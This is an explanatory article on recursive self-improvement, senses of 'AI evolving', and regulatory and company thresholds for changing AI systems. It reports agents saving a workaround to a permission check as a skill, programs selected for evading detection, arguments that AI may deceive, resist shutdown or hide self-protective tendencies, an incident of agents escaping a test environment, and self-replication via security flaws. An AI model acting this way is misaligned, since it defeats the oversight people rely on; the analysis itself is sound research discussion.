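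*Hyperagents* (2026) makes more of the improver modifiable. It combines a task agent, which performs tasks, and a meta agent, which modifies agents, in a single editable program, so the meta agent can rewrite the procedure it uses to make later changes. The system keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolutionary search.

This makes recursion possible but doesn't show that a later meta agent is better than an earlier one. The transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* doesn't show this either, because it moved the task agent together with the meta agent, so the two improvers did not start from the same learner. Two sets of reviewers for the audit at first counted the experiment as a swap test, but the audit finally rejected it for that reason.

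Srikanth and colleagues used AIDE², Weco AI's system of two nested loops, to run a proper comparison. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve programs within a fixed dollar budget. It sees one set of scores while it works, and the system grades its final solutions on hidden data. In the outer loop, another agent reads those grades and rewrites the inner agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the grade rises.

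Over eight days, the outer loop made 99 proposals and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749. The final agent chose among several research strategies instead of always refining its best solution, and it replaced the full history in its prompts with short summaries. The summaries made the typical prompt about 50 times shorter on two external benchmarks, which left more of the budget for trying things out.

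Seven of the 99 proposed changes were accepted, only moderately more than the 4.2 expected by chance according to the audit. Two other runs had two and four accepted changes, which brings the average for all three to 4.3. The count is therefore almost no evidence of improvement. One of the changes fixed a scoring script that had failed a whole set of tests whenever one test failed, so part of the rise in the grade may reflect better measurement.

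Four benchmarks that were not used for selection provide better evidence. The final agent did better than the original on all four and at least matched the production agent. However, an agent from halfway through the run did better than the final one on two of them, so the later changes did not help on every benchmark.

These results show that the inner agent improved, but a different agent made the improvements. In the main run, Weco's production agent did all the rewriting using Claude Opus 4.7, while the inner agents used the weaker Gemini 3 Flash. Each accepted version became the starting point for the next rewrite but never took over the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues call this loop recursive self-improvement, but under the definition here it is repeated improvement by a fixed improver.

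Srikanth and colleagues then ran an "ignition test" to see whether a discovered agent could do the rewriting better than the agent that had produced it. They compared the version from halfway through the run with the production agent, using each as the improver. Each made three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same inner agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The discovered agent reached that level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that they call the result inconclusive. Still, there was no obvious sign that the discovered agent was a worse improver than the agent that produced it. They considered the additional runs needed to settle the question too expensive.

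A-Evolve-Training provides weaker evidence of recursion. It increasingly discounted its own development score, which looks like an improvement in the improver, but the external score it relied on was a public leaderboard inside its loop. According to the audit, its developers do not present the results as evidence of recursive self-improvement.

### AI companies

Companies make a larger version of the same claim when they report that their models help build the next ones. Evidence for this claim can concern participation (how much of the work AI does) or acceleration (how much faster the work goes). Anthropic's figure for the share of its code that Claude writes concerns participation, as does OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex helped engineer itself. METR's assessment of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress concerns acceleration.

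High participation can go with little acceleration. Suppose AI writes 80 per cent of a company's code, and writing code used to take up 30 per cent of the research effort. AI has then taken over 24 per cent of the effort. If it does that part four times as fast, the new total is

0.76 + 0.24 ÷ 4 = 0.82

Research takes 82 per cent as long as before, so it is about 1.2 times as fast. Work other than coding, such as choosing experiments and waiting for their results, limits the gain. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, research would be only 1.4 times as fast.

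In a recursive process, each new model speeds up research more than the one before. Research might go from 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI to 1.5 and then 2 times as fast. If the multiplier stayed at 1.2, each model would still arrive sooner than it would have without AI, but the process would be accelerated rather than recursive. The better models must also be the cause of the rising multiplier, because more staff or computing power could produce the same acceleration.

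A company could investigate this with its own swap test. It would give some teams the old model and comparable teams the new one, with the same projects and computing power, and have outsiders judge the results. Burtsev observes that current benchmarks measure parts of the process, such as how well an agent runs machine-learning experiments, but not how an improvement in AI's research ability affects the productivity of later AI development.

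In a small experiment that anyone can repeat, Conitzer asked a commercial AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch, and it did so without further instructions. When he asked it to improve the new model, it tried many changes, apparently with some success. This is a clear case of AI building AI, but the new model was far less capable than the system that built it and could not have taken over the work. Conitzer attributes the gap partly to the small amount of computing power available to an ordinary user, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a company could do with its best model.

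Looking at one company at a time can also miss the effect. In Burtsev's model, companies benefit from each other's advances through published research, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Suppose an advance at either of two similar companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 within that company and adds 0.4 through its effect on the other. The combined figure is 1.1, so the process would amplify itself across the two companies together, though not within either one alone.

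Even with these measurements, people could disagree about whether a company had achieved recursive self-improvement, because they use the term differently. Weco applies it to a loop in which each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next. Burtsev applies it to a whole system of research and development, which may include human researchers. At an event in October 2026 organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, Conitzer joined a group that tried to set conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. The group soon realised it had to be clearer about what the term meant. One question was whether it covers a process that AI greatly speeds up while people still do some steps, which Conitzer thinks already happens. Another was whether it covers one in which people only supply hardware and approve the AI's proposals.

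## What people mean when they say that AI is evolving

"AI is evolving" can refer to a company's new model, a fraud detector that adjusts to new kinds of fraud, or programs that spread copies of themselves without anyone's permission. "Evolving" has at least five senses in writing about AI, and evidence that AI is evolving in one sense is usually not evidence that it is evolving in the others.

### Five senses of "evolving"

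In the loosest sense, "AI is evolving" means that the technology progresses as people keep building new products. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich include this sense in *The Selfish Machine?*, where they write that "the evolution of AI systems may not happen through small modifications and variations". They expect large leaps instead, as designers replace whole systems with ones built from scratch.

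People sometimes say that AI is evolving when they mean that a single system adapts while people are using it. Engineers call some such programs "evolving systems". *Super-forecasting the 'technological singularity' risks from artificial intelligence*, an article on AI and cybersecurity, quotes a definition of them as systems that "derive decision patterns from stream data produced by dynamically changing environments". An intrusion detector that adds a rule when attackers change their methods would be an example.

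In evolutionary search, engineers generate many candidate solutions, score them, and build new candidates from the best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes one such system, AlphaEvolve, as "a loop that mimics natural selection".

In self-revision, an agent changes its own memory, tools or instructions. Chen and colleagues describe a system "evolving its own harness, skills, and memory". Many researchers call such systems self-evolving agents.

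The last sense is population selection, in which some AI systems spread more than others because of traits they pass on. Hendrycks (2023) uses this sense in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* when he writes that "natural selection operates on systems that compete and vary".

| Sense | What varies | What carries over | Who selects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technological progress | Designs and products | Code, data and know-how that developers reuse | Developers, investors and customers | A comparison of old and new products |
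| Adaptation | One system's rules or settings over time | The system's own earlier state | Often nobody, because a fixed rule updates the system | Saved copies from two dates respond differently to the same input |
| Evolutionary search | Candidate programs, prompts or models | Code or text that goes into later candidates | A scoring program, usually one that people wrote | The search log, with parents, children and scores |
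| Self-revision | Possible edits to one agent | Whatever the agent keeps | The agent, a test or a person | A comparison of versions and a reset test |
| Population selection | Systems that exist side by side | Traits that copies or successors share with their predecessors | People, or nobody if the systems spread unaided | A trait becomes more common because its carriers leave more copies |

Establishing that AI systems are undergoing population selection requires counting copies and checking that they resemble the systems they came from. A benchmark score can't establish this, however fast it rises.

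### Lewontin's conditions

Whether any of this is natural selection depends on the definition. The most influential one comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who gave three conditions in 1970:

- The individuals in a population differ from one another.
- These differences affect how well the individuals survive and reproduce.
- Fitness is heritable, so parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that also do.

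The conditions for natural selection don't mention genes, so programs can meet them, but many don't. A thousand identical copies of a model have no variation. Most computer viruses reproduce at different rates but have no source of new variation, so Boudry and Friederich count them as a marginal case. If a chatbot spreads only because of an advertising campaign, its success doesn't depend on traits that a successor could inherit.

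In 1983 Lewontin also distinguished two ways a collection of things can evolve. In transformational evolution, the collection changes because each member does. His example is stars, which all age. In variational evolution, the kind Darwin's theory describes, the members can stay the same while the mix changes, because some kinds become more common and others die out.

By this distinction, a fraud detector that adapts undergoes transformational evolution. Evolutionary search is variational at the level of the candidate programs. Technological progress usually involves both kinds of evolution, since companies update some products and withdraw others.

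Copying may not be necessary for variational change. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* defines Darwinian evolution as a change in the distribution of variation that results from interactions with the environment that affect fitness. By that definition, a population can evolve even if its members only persist or disappear. Most biologists use stricter definitions, so anyone who claims that AI systems undergo natural selection should also say whether their definition requires reproduction.

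### One result with two causes

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates the two kinds of change:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is an agent's value for some trait, and z̄ is the population average. w is the number of copies an agent leaves in the next round, and w̄ is its average. An agent that carries on into the next round counts as one copy of itself. Δz is the difference in the trait between an agent and its copies. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. E is the average over the original agents.

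Suppose an operator runs 100 agents, and the trait is how often an agent checks its work per task. Half of the agents check once and half never do, so the average is 0.5. The operator replaces them with exact copies, at a rate of 1.5 for each agent that checks and 0.5 for each that doesn't. This gives 75 agents that check and 25 that don't. The average number of copies, w̄, is 1, and the covariance is

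(0.5 × 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0) − 1 × 0.5 = 0.25

The copies are exact, so Δz is 0 and selection accounts for the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

Now suppose the operator keeps all 100 agents and retrains each one to check 0.25 times more per task. Every w is 1, so the covariance is 0, and the second term accounts for the whole change.

| | Selective copying | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Average before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
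| Change from selection | 0.25 | 0 |
| Change within agents | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average after | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Population after | 75 check once, 25 never check | 50 check 1.25 times, 50 check 0.25 times |

Someone who sees only the two averages can't tell which happened. An unchanged average can also hide selection. If the operator copied selectively and then retrained the 75 checking agents to check a third less often, the average would return to 0.5 even though selection was as strong as before.

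The equation describes a change without explaining its cause. It applies equally whether the copying rates come from an operator's choice, a market or a program that spreads by itself. A positive covariance also doesn't prove that the trait caused the extra copying, because the agents that check their work might be copied more only because they are cheaper to run.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is probably the best-known current example of evolutionary search. It works as follows:

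1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and, usually, an evaluator that scores solutions.
2. AlphaEvolve puts some of the better programs found so far into a prompt.
3. Gemini language models propose changed versions. A fast model supplies many ideas and a stronger one supplies fewer but better suggestions.
4. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
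5. A database stores the programs, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which ones go into later prompts.

The programs vary, later programs inherit code from earlier ones, and the evaluator selects among them. But people still decide how the evaluator scores programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scoring rules that led to valid solutions.

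Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports results on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system rediscovered the best known solution in roughly 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, improving on a method from 1969. A scheduling rule it discovered for Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Outsiders can check the mathematics, but Google is the only source for the data-centre figure.

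One result affected Gemini itself. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made that operation 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. If "23 per cent faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the operation had taken up about 5 per cent of training time:

0.01 ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ 1.23) ≈ 0.053

VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* presents this as AlphaEvolve improving the systems that power it. The feedback loop is real but weak. The search changed a program that Google then used in training, but the Gemini models that proposed the change did not evolve during the search. A 1 per cent saving makes the next model slightly cheaper to train, but it doesn't show that the model will be better at finding such savings.

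Sometimes an AI system is used to improve a different model. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers applied AlphaEvolve to a neural network that plans the flow of electricity through a grid. The share of cases in which the network found a workable solution rose from 14 to over 88 per cent. This gain was in the network's performance, not in AlphaEvolve's or Gemini's.

Even saying that "the programs evolved" does not specify what changed in them. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four similar systems on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming, and sorted the edits into nine types. The most common type was tuning numbers already in the program. Structural changes were rarer, but each was more likely to raise the score.

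To find out how much tuning alone could achieve, researchers took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs on mathematics tasks and let a standard optimiser adjust the numbers in them, with only 24 tests for each program. The tuned program matched or beat the final result of the evolutionary run in 13 of 15 comparisons. Much of the later "evolution" on these tasks could therefore have been ordinary tuning.

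In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines added were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. On the programming tasks, two of the four systems overfitted the public tests on at least 30 per cent of the problems, so a higher public score did not always mean a better program. Pelleriti and colleagues did not test AlphaEvolve, and each run had only 100 rounds, so a larger search might behave differently. Their results still show why people who claim to have evolved a new algorithm should report the history of the search as well as the final score.

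### Self-evolving agents and misevolution

Biologists would not usually say that an animal evolves when it learns a new habit. A "self-evolving agent" is also generally one individual that changes, so at the level of the agent the evolution is transformational. Selection happens among its possible edits. The agent or another program generates several, a test picks one, and the agent keeps it. Some systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, also keep many versions of the agent and select among them.

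Like the other "self-" words, the term is useful only if a writer adds what the agent can edit and who accepts the edits.

An agent can also revise itself for the worse. Shao and colleagues called this "misevolution" in a 2025 paper, *Your Agent May Misevolve*, which examined changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. They found problems even in agents built on leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and others introduced security flaws when they created or reused tools. These problems arose from the way the agents normally improved and didn't require an attacker.

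Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give an example of how a single failure can become a lasting one. Two coding agents find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and saves nothing. The other saves it as a skill, gets a high score for the task, and uses the skill again. If developers later train a new model on the second agent's work, that model may learn the trick too.

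If the evaluator rewards finished tasks and ignores permissions, it will keep accepting the trick. A security check when the agent saves new skills could stop this.

It is harder to show that a successor inherited a fault. Gong and colleagues point out that several descendants can fail in the same way without passing the fault to one another. For example, they may share a base model that already had it. A tester could train one successor on the original agent's records and another on similar records that don't contain the fault. If only the first successor shows the fault, the records probably passed it on. The tester could also delete the saved skill from the original agent. If the behaviour continues, it must also be stored somewhere else.

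An agent that stores a bad shortcut is dangerous even if it has no drive to survive and does not compete with other agents. Researchers can already observe this kind of misevolution in existing systems.

### From "AI is evolving" to "AI will want to survive"

Arguments about AI and evolution often start with one sense of "evolution" and finish with another. Samuel Butler did this in 1863, when he predicted from the progress of machines that they would one day hold supremacy over the world. A more recent example is a warning that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave between 2016 and 2019, quoted by Boudry and Friederich, that if people do not program very capable AI correctly, natural selection "will favor those systems that prioritize their own survival above all else".

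Technological progress does not support the conclusion that AI systems will try to preserve themselves. Aircraft designs have evolved for more than a century, and no aircraft tries to avoid being scrapped. Adaptation does not support it either, since a fraud detector can adjust every day without its adjustments having any connection to its own survival. Evolutionary search keeps the programs that score well, and resisting deletion does not improve the score of a program for multiplying matrices.

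Population selection could support the conclusion only if protecting themselves causes systems to leave more copies, and those copies inherit the tendency. The process must also run for long enough, without developers removing the tendency as fast as it spreads.

Hendrycks makes the most developed case that something like this will happen. He thinks AI development already meets Lewontin's conditions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, explains that many developers make systems with different features, and competition determines which features become more common. In nature this process often produces selfish behaviour, such as male lions killing cubs. Altruism evolves mainly between relatives or where individuals can return favours, and Hendrycks thinks these conditions are unlikely to protect people from AI systems far more capable than they are.

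Hendrycks therefore expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour AI agents that replace people, deceive others and gain power. This can happen even if no developer wants it, because a company that restricts its agents more tightly may lose business to one that doesn't. He proposes countering this pressure by designing agents' motivations carefully, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

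### The reply from domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that the conditions are too weak to support the conclusion, because dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, pups inherit traits, and some dogs have more pups than others. Yet breeders have produced many gentle and obedient breeds, often by killing aggressive dogs or refusing to breed from them.

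Selection tends to produce selfish animals when nobody directs it, but when a breeder does, the result depends on what the breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses the broad definition to establish that AI undergoes natural selection, and then draws a conclusion that holds only for undirected selection. They call current AI domesticated because people still decide which systems to develop, copy and release.

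They also borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In a strongly Darwinian process, individuals inherit traits from a few parents and change in small steps. AI developers, by contrast, copy ideas from one another, redesign whole systems, and can partly predict what a change will do. The better they can predict this, the less reason there is to expect the results that blind selection would produce.

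Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) predicts that because developers select AI for usefulness, it will become submissive and even sycophantic, confirming people's unrealistic beliefs. This less dramatic danger seems a fair prediction of what selection by users would do. But the paper also claims that nothing in AI's selection or training would induce a desire for control, which is too strong, since customers may also pay for agents that are persistent and hard to interrupt.

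One objection is that a clever AI could see what its developers were selecting for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the argument assumes its own conclusion. Their answer works against the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but less well if an AI acquires a tendency to protect itself in another way, such as by imitating people in its training data. Selection could then favour the systems that best hide this tendency.

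Omohundro argues that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself. His argument does not depend on evolution, and they set it aside, so even a complete refutation of Hendrycks would leave open whether AI systems will resist being switched off.

### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS* on "evolvable AI", AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises without human control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates these with domesticated and feral AI. The two sides largely agree on the categories but disagree about how reliable the breeder's control is.

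*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two reasons for doubt. One is that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In an invented example, 1 per cent of a population of unwanted programs can avoid detection. Each round, the operator finds and deletes 90 per cent of the others, and the survivors copy themselves until the population returns to its old size. The evasive programs become ten times as common relative to the rest each round, so their share rises from 1 per cent to about 9, 50 and then 91 per cent over three rounds. If the operator instead shut everything down and rebuilt it from a safe copy, the programs would pass nothing on and evasion would not spread.

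The other reason is that dogs are a poor guide to AI. Farmers and breeders mostly selected for traits that did not affect their ability to control an animal's reproduction. AI developers select for intelligence, which may also make a system better at deceiving them and escaping. Harm doesn't require high intelligence, though, since the rabies virus has none and still manipulates the behavior of the animals it infects.

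AI could also evolve faster than living things, because it can pass on what it has learned and doesn't have to wait for lucky mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, an article about the paper, compares this to bacteria that pick up resistance genes from other lineages. A language model might work out which code would help it replicate, then find and add it. This would also make evolution less blind, so Boudry and Friederich could reply that the result would depend on what the model was trying to achieve.

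Boudry argued in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that such a future was further off than the paper suggested, and he repeated the case in *PNAS*. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that breeders will be able to judge complex AI only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic faults. Rare faults are indeed easy to miss, since one that appears once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 independent tests (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905).

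They also cited experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions, or copied themselves to other machines by exploiting security flaws. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. The experiments show that AI systems can replicate, which is one requirement of an ecosystem scenario, but not that the copies differ in heritable ways or that some kinds spread at the expense of others.

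In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replied that the whole debate confuses two meanings of "goal": an animal's lasting drives, which are tied to its own survival, and a program's narrow targets, which depend on the situation. Genes have "interests" only because their future numbers depend on what they do. He argues that nothing similar is true of a language model that deceives someone, and that its deception is at most apparent.

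This is a good argument against reading a survival instinct into a chatbot's words. It gives less reason to expect that AI systems won't cause harm, as Boudry partly concedes, because a system that only imitates a deceptive person can still deceive. His claim that AI systems sit idle until someone prompts them also fits a chatbot better than an agent that works on a task for days.

One reader commenting on Boudry's essay cited the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack shows that developers can lose control of their agents, but it is not evidence of population selection, which would have required the escaped agents to leave copies that inherited their differences and spread at different rates.

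The practical disagreement is narrower than the theoretical one. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, which reproduces part of the paper's abstract, lists proposals to restrict replication and to change selection pressures so that they work against deception. Boudry rejects the paper's appeal to the precautionary principle, which he thinks has blocked useful technologies such as nuclear power, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

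Enforcing such rules would require a way to tell when a system has become evolvable. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable limits and an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers the whole agentic system around a model. Based on the Price equation, useful measurements would be how many copies each variant leaves and how closely the copies resemble it.

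Two other evolutionary biologists, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, use the same theory to make a different claim. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, they suggest that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual, like the two microbes whose merger led to complex cells. Selection would then act on the combination, so it would no longer make much sense to ask whether AI would outcompete people.

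### Ambiguous sentences, rewritten

Most ambiguous sentences about evolving AI become clear once the writer names what changed and who chose the change. The first three originals below are real quotations, and the last two are invented.

| Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| "algorithms that can learn, evolve and optimize themselves" (Google DeepMind) | Language models propose changes to a program, and a scoring program decides which versions to build on. |
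| "AlphaEvolve improved the very systems that power itself" (VentureBeat) | AlphaEvolve found a faster method for one operation in Gemini's training. Google adopted it, and training now takes 1 per cent less time. |
| "AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge" (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research) | AI systems may soon make copies that inherit their differences, and people may not control which copies spread. |
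| "Our assistant evolves with you" (advertisement) | The assistant saves notes about your preferences and reads them in later conversations. Its weights stay the same. |
| "AI is evolving, so it will want to survive" | If AI systems that resist deletion leave more copies, and the copies inherit that tendency, resistance will become more common unless developers remove it. |

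## How laws and company safety rules define a system that changes

Regulators and company safety teams both have to decide which changes have consequences, but they use different tests. Product regulators compare a system with the version that passed its original assessment, while AI companies mostly try to establish whether AI is speeding up AI research. A system can meet one test without meeting the other, as when a hiring tool changes a lot from its assessed version but does no research. A model can also transform a company's research even if the model itself stays the same after its release.

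### Adaptiveness in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates many AI systems as products. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, describe adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. A spam filter that adjusts whenever a user marks a message as spam is adaptive in this sense, but a model that developers trained on a trillion words and then froze is not, because all its learning happened before it was in use.

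The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. In its February 2025 guidelines on the definition, the Commission explained that a system can count as AI even if it cannot learn after deployment. It added that an adapted system may give different results for the same inputs.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the amended text, has the same wording on adaptiveness as before. The changes listed in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* include later dates for high-risk systems, two new prohibitions and new enforcement powers for the EU's AI Office. The duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

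### Substantial modification

Change matters most for those duties. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and credit decisions. Before selling one, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Most providers carry out this check themselves.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under the definition the EU adopted in 2024, a change made after the system goes on the market or into service is a substantial modification if

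the original assessment did not foresee it, and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

A change is a substantial modification only if it was unplanned and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. An unplanned update that makes the software load faster is not a substantial modification if it does not affect compliance or purpose. An unplanned update that makes the software rank older applicants lower probably is one. If the company starts selling the software to decide which employees to dismiss, the purpose has changed, even if the code is the same.

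Under the 2024 text, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The provider of the ranking software could, for example, plan monthly retraining on new job titles, with set limits on how far the rankings may move. The exemption applies whether an engineer or the software starts the retraining.

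The Act also requires providers of these systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Ranking software that learns from past hiring decisions can create this feedback loop, because its rankings helped produce those decisions.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar approach for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since Congress amended the law in 2022, the manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to authorise a set of future changes together with the device. The document that describes them is a predetermined change control plan. FDA guidance from December 2024 asks for three parts when the device uses AI:

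1. A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the manufacturer to test them.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

The manufacturer can release a change that fits the plan and passes its tests without another submission. The ordinary rules apply to everything else.

Caption Guidance, AI software that guides a person taking ultrasound images of the heart, has such a plan. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the law specifically provided for these plans, and drew attention to the manufacturer's use of one in its 2021 action plan for AI in medical software. A hypothetical plan for such a device might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on more images if the new version leads users to a usable view at least as often as the old one. It would not allow the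 manufacturer to add a feature that diagnoses heart disease, because that is a different use.

The FDA's guidance on change control plans covers updates that a manufacturer makes by hand as well as automatic ones, so having a plan doesn't show that a device learns by itself. The plan's test protocol works much like the validation gate that Wang and colleagues propose for self-modifying agents, except that a regulator has reviewed the protocol first. In the EU, the provider usually judges its own plan.

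### The company thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks are mostly voluntary and set thresholds at which a company should add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has an "AI self-improvement" category with two levels.

A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". It also reaches that level if it brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such an improvement took about 20 weeks in 2024.

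OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI describes its Critical level as recursive self-improvement, which it defines as fully automated AI research. An AI system that does this research could therefore reach the level by building better models, even if it never changes itself.

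Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, also gives two ways to meet its threshold for AI research and development. The first requires that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second requires that the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. The second also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

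Anthropic (2026) reworded the threshold in April because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is very different from doubling the pace of progress. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling that pace means making two normal years of progress in one year, a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9).

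Suppose AI doubles the rate of algorithmic progress while computing power grows as before. Algorithms then improve ninefold in a year, and the combined gain is 3 × 9 = 27. Since the gains multiply, the rate of progress is

log 27 ÷ log 9 = 1.5 times the normal rate.

Reaching 81 without faster growth in computing power would require algorithms to improve 27-fold in one year, which normally takes three years.

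Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's work, sets separate levels for accelerating AI research and automating it. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" when people have used it to speed up AI development, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" when it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google recommends stronger security for the automation level, partly because it expects acceleration to come from models built into workflows and not from a model alone. The April 2026 revision combined the ML R&D area with the risk of misaligned models.

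| Threshold | Requires self-modification? | Requires faster AI progress? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | No | No, only a large benefit to researchers |
| OpenAI, Critical: superhuman scientist | No | No |
| OpenAI, Critical: generational improvement | No | Yes, five times the 2024 rate |
| Anthropic: replacing research staff | No | No |
| Anthropic: acceleration | No | Yes, twice the baseline rate, observed or expected |
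| Google, acceleration level 1 | No | Yes, but with no figure |
| Google, automation level 1 | No | No |

None of the thresholds requires self-modification, and an agent that rewrites its own control code every day may meet none of them. The acceleration thresholds also differ enough that the same company could meet one and not another. If AI made a company's progress 2.2 times as fast, an improvement that once took 20 weeks would take about nine. That speedup could meet Anthropic's threshold but would fall well short of OpenAI's, and Google's staff would have to decide whether it was "substantial".

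These rules suit their purpose better than a test for self-modification would, because rapid progress could leave too little time to build safeguards whether the models rewrite themselves or engineers use them to build successors. But crossing a threshold doesn't mean that any single system has improved itself.

### Who decides that a company has crossed the line

The companies themselves decide when a model has crossed a threshold. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 critique, objects that OpenAI has not defined "superhuman research-scientist". Narrow systems already outperform people at some research tasks, so a definition needs to distinguish a superhuman research-scientist from those systems. The critique also notes that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but no external evaluators tested it for self-improvement.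 It proposes that independent bodies decide when a model crosses the threshold.

Anthropic's threshold shows how difficult that decision can be even with outside access. In August 2026 the company put its acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

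METR's later estimate of 1.9, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, has a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Benchmark scores alone therefore could not show whether the company was above or below 2.

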